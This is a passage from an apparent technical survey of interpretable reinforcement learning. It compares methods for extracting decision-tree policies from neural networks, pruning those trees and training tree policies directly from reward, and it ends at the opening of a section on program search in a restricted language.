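CART needs extra nodes to approximate a slanted boundary in the teacher's policy because its tests are axis-aligned. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) show this in *MoËT* with a square grid that has one exit on the left and one on the right. The best policy goes left from squares below the diagonal and right from squares above it. To copy this policy, VIPER needs 9 nodes on a 5 by 5 grid and 21 on a 10 by 10 grid. Their own method needs 3 nodes on every grid because it learns a single line close to the diagonal.

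MoËT stands for "mixture of expert trees". It consists of several trees and a gate, which computes one weighted sum of the inputs for each tree and turns the sums into probabilities of using each tree. Training alternates between the trees and the gate. For an example with input *x* and teacher's action *y*, tree *j* receives the share

$$h_j = \frac{g_j(x)\,P_j(y \mid x)}{\sum_e g_e(x)\,P_e(y \mid x)}$$

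where *g* is the gate's probability for a tree and *P* is the probability the tree gives to the teacher's action. Each tree then grows by CART, with Gini impurity computed from these shares in place of whole examples, and the gate shifts toward the trees that predicted well. In the version meant for reading and verification, the policy uses only the tree with the highest gate score.

On cart-pole, the best mixture had two trees with no tests, so the gate alone determined the action. It pushed right if 2.18 × position + 7.22 × velocity + 20.64 × angle + 25.33 × angular velocity exceeded −1. The mixture's action matched the teacher's in over 99% of states, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth six. On lunar lander, Vasic and colleagues increased the depth of VIPER's trees until more depth stopped helping, at 20 levels. The best of these trees scored about 215, and the best mixture scored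 over 260.

These are the best of dozens of models, and picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. Vasic and colleagues therefore reran the selected models, and the mixtures stayed ahead in most cases. The mixtures are harder to read, however, because the reader has to work out a weighted sum of all the inputs for every tree before following the tree itself. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged in *MAVIPER* that the improvement over VIPER did not justify the extra complexity.

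Robots often need continuous actions, such as a motor force, which a leaf with one fixed value can only crudely approximate. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses oblique tests and puts a linear formula in each leaf for each action dimension. To find a test, the algorithm tries many random oblique splits and improves the best one by evolutionary search, judging each split by how well separate linear formulas fit the two sides. It then drops inputs that contribute little and merges neighbouring leaves that behave alike.

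ORCAID also selects its training states differently. A teacher visits some regions, such as those near the starting state, far more often than others. To balance the data across regions, ORCAID groups the visited states into clusters, picks clusters with equal probability, adds a little noise to their centres and records the action the teacher would take at each resulting state. VIPER instead gives more weight to states where a bad action would reduce future reward the most. On nine control tasks, ORCAID's models were smaller than those of competing methods, copied the teacher more closely and performed better.

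### Several agents at once

When several agents act together, the simplest approach is to extract one tree at a time while neural teachers control the other agents. Milani and colleagues call this IVIPER. It suits cases where only one agent needs to be readable. If every agent is given a tree, each tree must work with other trees after learning to work with neural teachers. This mismatch is greatest when the trees are small, because small trees differ most from their teachers.

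MAVIPER, their main method, grows the trees together:

- **Weights:** An agent's weight in a state is the cost of its own worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do. IVIPER assumes that the others act like their teachers.
- **Growth:** The trees take turns, each adding one level at a time.
- **Filtering:** Before each new level, the algorithm predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do. If too few of them will match their teachers in some state, it removes that state from the data, since one correct action is of little use when the rest of the team gets it wrong.

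In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets, only one of which the attacker wanted. Both IVIPER trees relied mostly on the position of that target, so the defenders tended to crowd around it. The two MAVIPER trees usually relied on different targets. With trees of depth four, against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%. Removing either the new weights or the predictions made the results worse.

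MAVIPER's advantage over plain copying depends on the task. MAVIPER did no better when the attacker used a tree, probably because the attacker's best strategy is simple.

### Charging each action its own cost

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) addresses VIPER's worst-action assumption. Its method, Dpic, changes how the tree chooses its splits. For each group of states, it adds up the value each possible action would lose, using the teacher's advantage *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), and gives the leaf the action with the smallest total loss. In a state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the second action now has a loss of 0.1 and the third a loss of 10.

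A greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing a split when the same action has the lowest cost on both sides of every possible split, because no split then lowers the total cost. A good choice might still make the next split useful. Li and colleagues solve this by scoring splits with entropy, which improves whenever the costs within a group become more unequal, even if the lowest-cost action stays the same.

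Small trees need a further correction because Dpic takes its examples from the teacher's episodes, and a small tree soon reaches states the teacher doesn't visit. Li and colleagues add a fixed penalty for each disagreement to keep the tree closer to the teacher. On 200-step cart-pole with at most seven nodes, Dpic averaged 112.5 without the penalty and 194.0 with it. With 31 nodes, it reached 199.2 even without the penalty. Variants of Dpic had the best score in 15 of 18 comparisons, but this overstates the method's advantage because there were four variants and the researchers chose the size of the penalty by its return.

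In Pong, Li and colleagues trained VIPER on the teacher's episodes alone, and its score fell to −7.6, which shows how much VIPER depends on episodes played by the tree. Dpic, also trained only on the teacher's episodes, got a perfect score of 21 with tree size limited to 80, so perfect play does not require the 769 nodes of the original VIPER tree. Dpic's trees also visited states more like the teacher's, with a distance of 0.09 between the two distributions on a standard measure, compared with 0.34 for ordinary VIPER.

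*RGMDT* (2024) also uses the values of all actions. It treats extraction as a clustering problem, grouping observations by their action values so that one action suits every observation in a leaf. It proves a bound on the gap in return between the teacher and the extracted tree, for any chosen tree size.

### Return or agreement with the teacher

All these methods except ORCAID mainly try to preserve return. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that this is the wrong aim if the tree has to explain what the network does, because the tree can't explain the network's choice when the two choose different actions. Their method, FIPE, scores each new tree by its return minus a penalty for differing from the network, and keeps it only if it scores higher than the previous tree.

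They tested it on battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with three or eight soldiers on each side:

| | Agreement, 3 soldiers | Wins, 3 soldiers | Agreement, 8 soldiers | Wins, 8 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |

In the larger battle, VIPER's tree agreed with the teacher almost exactly as often as DAgger's did, but it almost never won. Liu and colleagues attribute this to VIPER's resampling, which discards many examples and leaves the tree unprepared for rare situations. None of the three methods produced a good tree for this battle.

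A policy that often disagrees with its teacher can also earn a high return. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extracted simple policies for two Atari games. One, a logistic regression, agreed with its teacher in 82.9% of states but played badly. The other, a tree for *Road Runner*, agreed in only 54.7% but slightly outscored its teacher. The low agreement is not surprising, because their method looks for one state on the border between each pair of actions and fits the tree only to those states, which gives 153 examples for a game with 18 actions.

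The right measure of an extracted tree depends on whether the tree or the network will act. If the tree will replace the network, the measure is return, and disagreements with the network that don't lower it are harmless. If the network will keep acting and the tree is there to explain it, every disagreement is a wrong explanation, even if the tree would earn a high return.

### Pruning after extraction

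Another way to get a small tree is to extract a large one and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic start from their trees of up to 1,024 leaves and remove the parts that the policy rarely uses:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes. The batch size is the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, so it starts at 32.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
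4. If the return is acceptable, keep the cut. If not, undo it, halve the batch and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary. Set aside any node whose removal fails.
5. Wherever two leaves under the same test name the same action, replace the test with a single leaf. This never changes the policy's behaviour.
6. Count the visits again and repeat. When no candidates remain, retry the nodes set aside earlier, and stop when none can go.

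Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because a rarely visited node may be essential. A branch that rescues a falling lander might run only once in 50 episodes, like state B in the earlier example, and pruning by visit count alone would remove it early.

The lowest acceptable return depends on the last accepted tree:

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{last}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

Suppose the original tree scores 200, each cut may lower the score by at most Δ = 10, and the floor Φ is 160. The ceiling Γ is then 190. If the last tree scored 195, the next must reach 185. If the last scored 165, the next must reach 160 because of the floor. If the last scored 230 by luck, the next needs only 190 because of the ceiling. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from this formula by taking the lower of the floor and the last return minus Δ. After a score of 165 it would accept 155, and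 the return could keep falling, so the formula is the one to use.

For lunar lander with continuous controls, where the teacher scored 262 and 200 counts as a solution, the tree's return changed as follows:

| Leaves | Mean return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
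| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree keeps 87% of the original tree's return with 3% of its leaves. Pruning the tree to 121 leaves lowers the return by 100 points, but further pruning recovers most of the loss. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the tree improved because it lost branches that had fitted noise in the data.

Chance may also play a part. Removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree seems to lower the score by 38 points, but with spreads this wide, a difference of that size would be unremarkable if each score came from 20 episodes. If each came from 100, the difference would be about two standard errors. Since the procedure uses such scores to accept or reject each cut, it tends to keep trees that scored well by chance. Anyone who picks the 32-leaf tree from this list should test it again on new episodes.

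On most of the tasks, this method beat two simpler ones: cutting the tree at a fixed depth and removing splits in nearly uniform groups. It also leaves a record of how each cut affected the return, which a reviewer can check. The comparison included only pruning methods, so it doesn't show whether VIPER limited to 32 leaves from the start would do as well.

### Signs of a bad extraction

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
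|---|---|---|
| The tree matches the teacher on the teacher's states but earns little when it acts | The tree reaches states that the examples don't cover, or errs where much is at stake | Collect states from the tree's own episodes and weight them by cost |
| The return stops rising as the tree gets deeper | The inputs lack something the teacher uses, or the boundary is slanted | Add the missing inputs or allow oblique tests |
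| The tree tests the same two inputs over and over with slightly different thresholds | A staircase is standing in for a slanted line | Add the difference of the two inputs as a new input, or allow oblique tests |
| A few states fill most of the resampled data | Some weights are extreme | Cap the weights or mix in unweighted examples |
| The return is good but agreement is low | The tree acts well in its own way | Nothing, if the tree will act; add a penalty for disagreement if it has to explain the network |
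| Each tree works with neural teammates, but a team of trees fails | Each tree learned with teammates that are no longer there | Grow the trees together |
| The tests refer to nameless image features | The inputs have no meaning for the reader | Replace the inputs before refitting |
| The chosen tree scores lower on new episodes | It won the selection by luck | Use more test episodes and choose again |

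When an extracted tree performs badly, it is often unclear whether the inputs or the algorithm is the cause. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* tests this on DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent needs a key to open a door. The paper runs CART and VIPER twice each, once with object positions relative to the agent and once with absolute coordinates. If the same algorithm produces a good tree from relative positions and a bad one from absolute coordinates, the inputs are the cause.

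Sometimes these changes are not enough. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER matched its PPO teacher on cart-pole but scored 0.55 on DoorKey, where the teacher scored 0.97. One possible reason is that no tree of the permitted size can do what the teacher does (a representation gap). In that case, copying the teacher more closely is the wrong goal, because the best small tree may behave quite differently, as the "always right" policy did in the corridor.

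## Training a tree policy directly from reward

When a small tree can't represent a neural network's policy well enough to imitate it, the alternative is to search directly for the tree with the highest reward.

### When the best small tree is a poor copy

In a simple example, a car drives along a road with six stretches and three lanes. It moves forward one stretch per step, and its policy's only input is which stretch comes next. The safe lane gives a reward of 0.9 per stretch. The left and right lanes give 1, but hitting a pothole brings a penalty of 5. The right lane has potholes on stretches 1, 3 and 5, and the left lane has them on stretches 2, 4 and 6. The optimal policy alternates between left and right and gets a total reward of 6.

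A tree with two leaves can ask only one question about the stretch, so it cannot alternate. Here are two such trees:

| Policy | Agreement with the optimal policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left on stretch 1, right on the rest | 4 of 6 | −4 |
| Left on stretch 1, safe lane on the rest | 1 of 6 | 5.5 |

No two-leaf tree agrees with the optimal policy on more than four stretches, and none earns more than 5.5. A tree that CART fits to the optimal policy's actions never uses the safe lane, because the optimal policy never does. VIPER's weights do not help, because the worst action loses 5 on every stretch and so every stretch gets the same weight. Dpic, which takes into account the loss from each action, would at least choose the safe lane for a leaf that covers several stretches, because that lane loses only 0.1 each time.

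The example is a smaller version of PotholeWorld, a test problem from *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021). PotholeWorld's road is 50 units long, and the rewards are the same. With limited tree depth, the paper's direct method produced trees that stayed in the safe lane. These got more reward than VIPER's trees, which were still trained to copy the swerving.

In most tasks, a policy's actions affect which states come next, so a tree trained to copy a teacher can waste leaves on states it rarely reaches. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show this on a frozen lake, a 12 by 12 grid with holes in the ice. The agent slips, moving in the chosen direction or in either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. The optimal policy often crosses the right-hand part of the lake. VIPER's tree, limited to three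 levels, used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions there, but it rarely got that far and fell into holes on the left. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19, while a tree of the same depth optimised for return scored 0.68.

### Regrowing the tree as the agent learns

Researchers trained trees on reward before deep networks became common. In 2005, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel described fitted Q iteration, which learns from a fixed batch of recorded steps. For each step, it computes the same kind of target that a deep Q-network learns from. It grows regression trees to predict these targets, uses the trees to compute new targets, and repeats. The method needs no gradients, but Silva and colleagues object that regrowing the trees from scratch is inefficient on realistic problems and may never converge.

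The trees also tend to be large, even on simple problems, as Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) note in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*. One reason is that the trees predict Q-values. Two states with different Q-values need different leaves even if the same action is best in both, whereas a policy tree could put them in one leaf.

DTPO, the method Vos and Verwer used to train cart-pole trees that matched PPO networks, needs only a simulator. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. After each batch of experience, it regrows the tree, using the splitting heuristics of regression trees to find one with a better training loss. At the end, it rounds each leaf to one action.

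### Soft trees and the cost of hardening them

A tree can also be made smooth enough for ordinary gradient training. In a soft tree, each node answers its question with a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. Silva and colleagues use

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \varphi)}}$$

where *x* is the list of observations, β gives each of them a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer changes near it. The policy then blends the leaves. Suppose μ is 0.7, the "yes" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "no" leaf with probability 0.2. The tree pushes right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A small change in any weight changes this figure slightly, so PPO can train the tree as it would a network.

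Silva and colleagues chose a policy-gradient method after studying a chain of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. The Q-learning update to the threshold is zero at five values, and training can stall at any of them, while the policy-gradient update is zero only at about 2.47. They analyzed only this small case, with the rest of the tree already set to its best values.

A soft tree is difficult to read because every node combines all the observations and every leaf contributes to every action. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it after training. At each node, they keep only the observation with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

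This can change the policy drastically. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, print a soft cart-pole tree whose top node tests whether

−1.14 × position − 0.30 × velocity + 0.94 × angle + 0.11 × angular velocity + 0.99

is positive. The hardening rule keeps the angle, and the test becomes "angle > −1.05 radians". But a cart-pole episode ends when the pole tilts by 0.21 radians, so the answer is always yes and the agent never uses the "no" half of the tree. Choosing the largest weight regardless of its sign would keep the cart's position, which matters less for balancing.

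The measured losses vary widely:

| Experiment | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues, cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Silva and colleagues, lunar lander | 97.9 | −88.0 | 87.7 |
| Silva and colleagues, tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| Marton and colleagues, cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Marton and colleagues, lunar lander | −124 | −221 | 241 |
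| Marton and colleagues, pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −191 |

Silva and colleagues report the best of several tree sizes, which may partly explain why their cart-pole tree still performed well after hardening. Their hardened trees also earned up to seven times as much reward as a tree fitted to the best model's recorded actions, but fitting a tree this way is plain behaviour cloning, a weak form of extraction. Vos and Verwer tried Silva and colleagues' method on 13 problems with finitely many states and left it out of their analysis because it did no better than acting at random.

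Training a soft tree requires a simulator and gradients but no model of the task, and the tree can take continuous observations. Failures are easy to miss because the training curve shows the soft tree's return, which can be high even when the hardened tree that people will read performs very poorly. The hardened tree therefore needs to be tested separately.

### Hard splits with a substitute gradient

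SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, avoids hardening by keeping the tree hard throughout training. It starts with a full tree of fixed depth. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every observation, and it tests only the observation with the highest score. For an observation *s* and threshold τ, the answer is

$$\text{round}\big(\sigma(s - \tau)\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in a soft tree. Rounding turns the answer into 0 or 1, but it also makes the slope zero almost everywhere, so gradient training has nothing to follow. SYMPOL uses a straight-through gradient. It rounds when it computes the action, but when it computes the update it acts as if the rounding had not happened.

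Suppose a node tests whether the pole's angle exceeds 0.05, and the angle is 0.10. The curve gives 0.51, which rounds to 1, so the answer is yes. Raising the threshold to 0.06 would not change the answer, so the true slope is zero. The update instead uses the slope of the unrounded curve, which is about −0.25. If the "yes" branch turned out worse than expected in this state, the update raises the threshold a little. Once many such updates have pushed the threshold past 0.10, the answer changes to no. The same method adjusts the scores, so a node can switch from testing one observation to testing another. The unrounded slope is only a substitute for the true one, and following it is not guaranteed to lead to the best tree.

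Training is less stable than for a network, because changing the top test can send most states to different leaves. PPO is also an on-policy method, which means, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains, that each update uses only fresh data from the latest policy. A bad split therefore spoils the next batch of data too. SYMPOL counters this in several ways:

- It collects more steps between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial number, and enlarges its batches at the same rate.
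- It keeps the scores and the leaf values small, so that the tree can still change its mind about which observation to test or which action to take.
- It uses a neural network to estimate the value function. This network guides training but has no part in choosing actions afterwards.

Removing any of these changes lowered the average return. The comparison with other methods averages 25 test episodes, five from each of five training runs:

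| | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | −323 |
| Tree copied from a network, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | −1,251 |
| Tree copied from a network, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | −854 |
| VIPER, depth 8 | 480 | −75 | −169 | not applicable |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −1,343 |
| Network | 500 | −72 | 241 | −191 |

In acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm. VIPER cannot handle the continuous forces in the pendulum task. After redundant tests were removed, SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 60 for the copied trees of depth 5 and 292 for those of depth 8. On these tasks, direct training gave better policies than extraction at a similar size, and its advantage was clearest on the pendulum.

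On grid puzzles, the results were closer. SYMPOL scored 0.953 on a puzzle with a gap in a wall of lava and VIPER scored 0.801, but the network VIPER imitated scored 0.760. On DoorKey, SYMPOL's and VIPER's trees both scored 0.96. The much lower score that *DiPRL* reports for VIPER on a puzzle of that name is therefore probably due more to its set-up than to a limit on what small trees can do.

Marton and colleagues emphasise that SYMPOL loses no information, because the tree that people read is the tree that PPO trained. That tree can still perform poorly. SYMPOL's lunar-lander score of −57 is far below the 200 that some extracted trees have passed, including Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree for the version with continuous controls. SYMPOL's trees could have up to 128 leaves, so its training may be failing to find good trees.

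SYMPOL needs gradients and a simulator that can produce many episodes. Training it for a million steps took less than 30 seconds with fast simulation software, about as long as training a neural network. Failure is visible in the training curves, which level off at a low reward or differ widely between runs.

### Solving for the best tree

If the whole decision process is known, Vos and Verwer's OMDT (optimal MDP decision trees) can determine whether a better tree of the same size exists, which the methods above cannot do. It writes the task as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. Such a program maximizes a linear formula under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

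The central variable is *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted by γ. With *R*(*s*, *a*) for the expected reward and *p*₀(*s*) for the probability of starting in *s*, the program is

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s',a,s)\,x(s',a) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The constraint says that the agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Up to this point, the program is a textbook method for finding an unrestricted optimal policy. OMDT adds variables that describe a tree. Each node selects one observation and one threshold, each leaf selects one action, and the answers at the nodes route every state to a leaf. Let π(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the tree takes action *a* in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. A last constraint connects the two parts:

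$$x(s,a) \le \frac{\pi(s,a)}{1-\gamma}$$

If the tree doesn't take an action in some state, *x* must be zero for that state and action. Otherwise, the limit on *x* is 100 for γ = 0.99, which has no effect because no discounted count can exceed 100.

While the solver runs, it keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. If the tree's return reaches the bound, the solver has proved the tree optimal for that size. If time runs out first, a better tree of that size could improve the return by at most the remaining gap.

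Vos and Verwer solved 13 problems with 16 to 2,424 states, using trees of depth three, which have at most seven tests. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher, so a poor teacher cannot explain its losses. Some of the results, on the scale from 0 for random to 1 for the unrestricted optimum, were:

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
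| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

After two hours, OMDT did better on eight problems, equally well on three and worse on two. The XOR problem, where the right action depends on the combination of two observations, exposes a different weakness from the frozen lake. A depth-three tree can represent the optimal policy for XOR, so copying the teacher is the right goal, but greedy CART cannot find the splits.

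Seven tests were enough to come close to the unrestricted optimum in eight of the 13 problems. In one of these, where a robot navigates a three-dimensional grid, a program that copied the optimal policy exactly needed 68 tests, but OMDT's tree earned the same return with seven.

OMDT proved its tree optimal within two hours on seven problems. The proof took two seconds for the smallest lake and about 42 minutes for an inventory problem with 101 states and 100 actions. The optimization program that OMDT solves grows linearly with the number of states, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the program's size.

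Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, try to go further by splitting the problem into rounds. In each round, SPOT computes the Q-function of the current tree and looks for the tree *f* with the largest

$$\sum_s w(s)\,Q^{\text{old}}(s, f(s))$$

where *w* is a weight for each state. Because *Q*^old stays fixed during a round, states no longer depend on one another through the transitions. The search can branch only on the tree's tests and actions. For any partly specified tree, it computes an upper bound state by state, by listing the leaves each state could still reach and taking the best action available there. Several processors can share this work.

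SPOT was much faster than a standard solver. On a 4,093-state model of the FireWire communication protocol, one round took the standard solver 11,528 seconds and SPOT 16 seconds on ten processor cores. On a 7,958-state model of another protocol, the standard solver exceeded its limit of 14,800 seconds, while SPOT took 43 seconds.

These times are for one round, and finding the best tree in every round does not guarantee the best tree overall. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches the optimum if some tree of the permitted size can represent an unrestricted optimal policy. This condition rules out a representation gap, the main reason for skipping the teacher. With a smaller tree, a change that looks good under the old Q-function may make the policy worse, because that Q-function is calculated as if the old tree will choose all later actions. SPOT therefore returns the best tree found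 in any round.

With an hour for each method and trees of depth three, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine problems and lost on four. When started from a five-minute OMDT solution, SPOT scored 0.64 on FireWire, against OMDT's 0.05, but only 0.65 on the tiger problem, against OMDT's 0.81. Some reported gains of several hundred percent are between scores near zero, such as a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029. At depth four, SPOT won on seven of the nine problems without a starting solution. The experiments did not include VIPER, so they do not show how SPOT compares with extraction at equal depth.

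OMDT and SPOT both need a finite list of states with every transition probability and reward. Cart-pole's state is four continuous numbers, so its state space would first have to be divided into cells, and the tree would be optimal only for that approximation. When OMDT fails, it reaches its time limit with the upper bound on return still far above the return of the best tree it has found. SPOT has no such overall bound, so the simplest way to check its result is to compare runs that start from different trees.

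### Turning questions into actions

Topin and colleagues change the task so that any policy for the new version is a tree for the old one. In an iterative bounding MDP, the policy cannot see the observations. It sees only a lower and an upper bound on each, initially the full range, and can tighten them by asking questions. A step in cart-pole might go as follows, with each observation scaled to run from 0 to 1:

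1. The pole's angle is 0.7, but the policy sees only that it lies between 0 and 1.
2. It asks whether the angle is above 0.5. The bounds become 0.5 and 1, and the agent pays a small penalty.
3. It pushes right. The cart moves, and all the bounds return to 0 and 1.

Each question corresponds to an inner node, and each action to a leaf. To extract the tree, an algorithm starts with the full range of every feature and checks what the policy chooses. If the policy chooses a question, the algorithm follows both possible answers, and it continues until every branch ends in an action. The policy can be a neural network during training, because the tree reproduces its decisions exactly. The penalty discourages questions that add less reward than the penalty subtracts, and forbidding questions after a given number limits the tree's depth.

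During training, a second network estimates Q-values from both the bounds and the true observations. It can use the true observations because it only helps compute updates. The network that chooses actions still receives only the bounds.

Topin and colleagues combined this with several learning algorithms. In a production task where some items require others, their trees matched VIPER's return with about four levels instead of six. In PotholeWorld, where 50 is the maximum, the results varied by algorithm:

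| Method | Return | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER with a deep Q-network as teacher | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| Bounding MDP with a deep Q-network | 46.9 | 5.4 |
| Bounding MDP with PPO | 45.4 | 1.0 |
| Bounding MDP with nearest-neighbour Q-estimates | 49.2 | 9.7 |

The PPO result is hardly better than staying in the safe lane throughout, which yields a reward of about 45. The best result came from a method that estimates Q-values from similar stored cases instead of with a neural network.

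Kohler and colleagues investigated why deep reinforcement learning has trouble learning tree policies directly from reward. They built seven toy problems, each with 16 points to classify using two observations. A tree with two levels of questions solves each problem perfectly. Neither PPO nor a related method, TRPO, consistently found that tree, even with a second network that received all the information.

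One difficulty is that the policy must act on partial information without memory. Its only record of earlier questions is the bounds, and it must always take the same action whenever the bounds are the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how this can trap an agent. If two situations look identical but one requires going left and the other requires going right, the agent can get stuck whichever direction the policy always chooses. The best memoryless policy may then have to choose at random, which an ordinary decision tree cannot do.

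In the toy experiments, the best tree was also the best fixed policy, so that problem does not explain why training failed. The main cause was errors in the networks' approximations. Kohler and colleagues replaced the networks with tables and computed every gradient exactly, and training then consistently found the best tree. When they put a neural network back in place of the policy table, training got stuck at a worse tree within a few iterations. With a neural Q-function instead, some runs succeeded and many did not.

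They also describe how training goes wrong. Asking a question carries an immediate penalty and helps only if the agent knows how to use the answer, which it does not at first, so training makes questions less likely. The policy gradient multiplies each update by the action's current probability, so if the chance of asking falls from 50% to 1%, the update toward asking becomes 50 times weaker. PPO often ended with a tree that asked no questions and always took the same action.

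For classification, Kohler and colleagues give an algorithm that provably approaches the best tree. The agent's answers do not affect which example comes next, so the bounds alone determine how likely each possible example is, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. In a control task such as cart-pole, the policy's actions change which states occur, and their paper leaves finding an algorithm with such a guarantee as an open problem.

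Tables also grow quickly. With *d* observations, *p* possible thresholds for each question and at most *M* questions in a row, there can be up to (2*pd*)^*M* different sets of bounds. For cart-pole, which has four observations, three questions give up to 512 sets with one threshold and 373,248 with nine.

Iterative bounding MDPs need only a simulator, known ranges for the observations and a modified learning algorithm, but their published successes are on small tasks. A tree that has no questions, or that keeps adding questions without reaching an action, is a clear sign that training failed. A tree with one or two questions and a mediocre return is harder to judge, because it may be the best tree possible under the penalty for each question. Lowering the penalty and training again can help show whether the penalty or the training was at fault.

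### Choosing between extraction and direct training

A tree meant to explain a network that will stay in use must be extracted from that network, because a tree trained from reward has no connection to it. If the tree itself will be the policy, the choice between extraction and training from reward depends on how much is known about the task and how small the tree must be.

OMDT is a good place to start when there is a complete model with up to a few hundred states and the tree is limited to about eight leaves. VIPER is still worth running at the same depth, because it did better than OMDT on tic-tac-toe, the largest of the 13 problems. OMDT's upper bound applies to every tree of that size, so it can also show whether VIPER's tree leaves much room for improvement. With several thousand states, SPOT can refine the better of the two methods' trees.

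With only a simulator, extraction is usually the cheaper first attempt if a good network already exists. In the 2025 experiments of Kohler and colleagues, extracted policies nearly always matched their teachers on classic control tasks, though on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Extracting trees of several sizes helps to find the cause of a loss:

- If the tree at the size limit earns nearly as much as the network, direct training has little to add.
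- If larger trees do well but the tree at the limit does badly, the limit may rule out the network's strategy. SYMPOL or DTPO may then find a simpler strategy that suits a small tree.
- If even large trees do badly, the inputs or the single-observation tests are probably at fault, and a directly trained tree would have the same handicap.

Direct training with a simulator should include several runs from different random starts, because one bad early split can ruin a run. Comparisons with trees extracted from a neural policy should use the final hard trees, with the same size limit, on new episodes.

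## Searching for a program in a restricted language

A tree chooses each action from the current observation alone, so it cannot count or repeat a routine until it works. A program can do both if its language has the right constructs. Good programs are hard to find, though, because one edit can make a working program useless, and in most languages there is no gradient to guide the search.

### Designing the language

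No search can return a program that the grammar excludes, so the design of the DSL comes first. Verma and colleagues built theirs for TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy receives 29 sensor readings and sets the steering and the accelerator. Their sketch relies on PID control. A PID controller moves a sensor reading toward a target by adding three weighted terms: the present error (proportional), the sum of recent errors (integral) and the latest change in the reading (derivative). In simplified notation, with a vertical bar between alternatives, the grammar is:

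```
P ::= target - latest reading
I ::= sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
D ::= previous reading - latest reading
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B ::= c0 + c1*sensor1 + ... + ck*sensork > 0 | B or B | B and B
E ::= C | if B then E else E
```

The search has to find the number of branches, the sensors, the conditions and the constants. One resulting program controls the accelerator. The original writes out two controllers in full, but they differ only in their target, so it shortens to:

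```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

accelerate = 3.97  * (target - rpm)
           + 0.01  * sum of (target - rpm) over the last five readings
           + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm)
```

Suppose the car is in the middle of the track and its engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, has been steady at 0.40. The output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.16. If the engine speed had been 0.399 until the last step, the third term would subtract about 0.05 because the speed is already rising. If the car leaves the centre line, the target drops to 0.40 and the output to zero. The higher target applies only in a very narrow band of the full range of track positions, which runs from −1 to 1.

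### Imitating a neural driver

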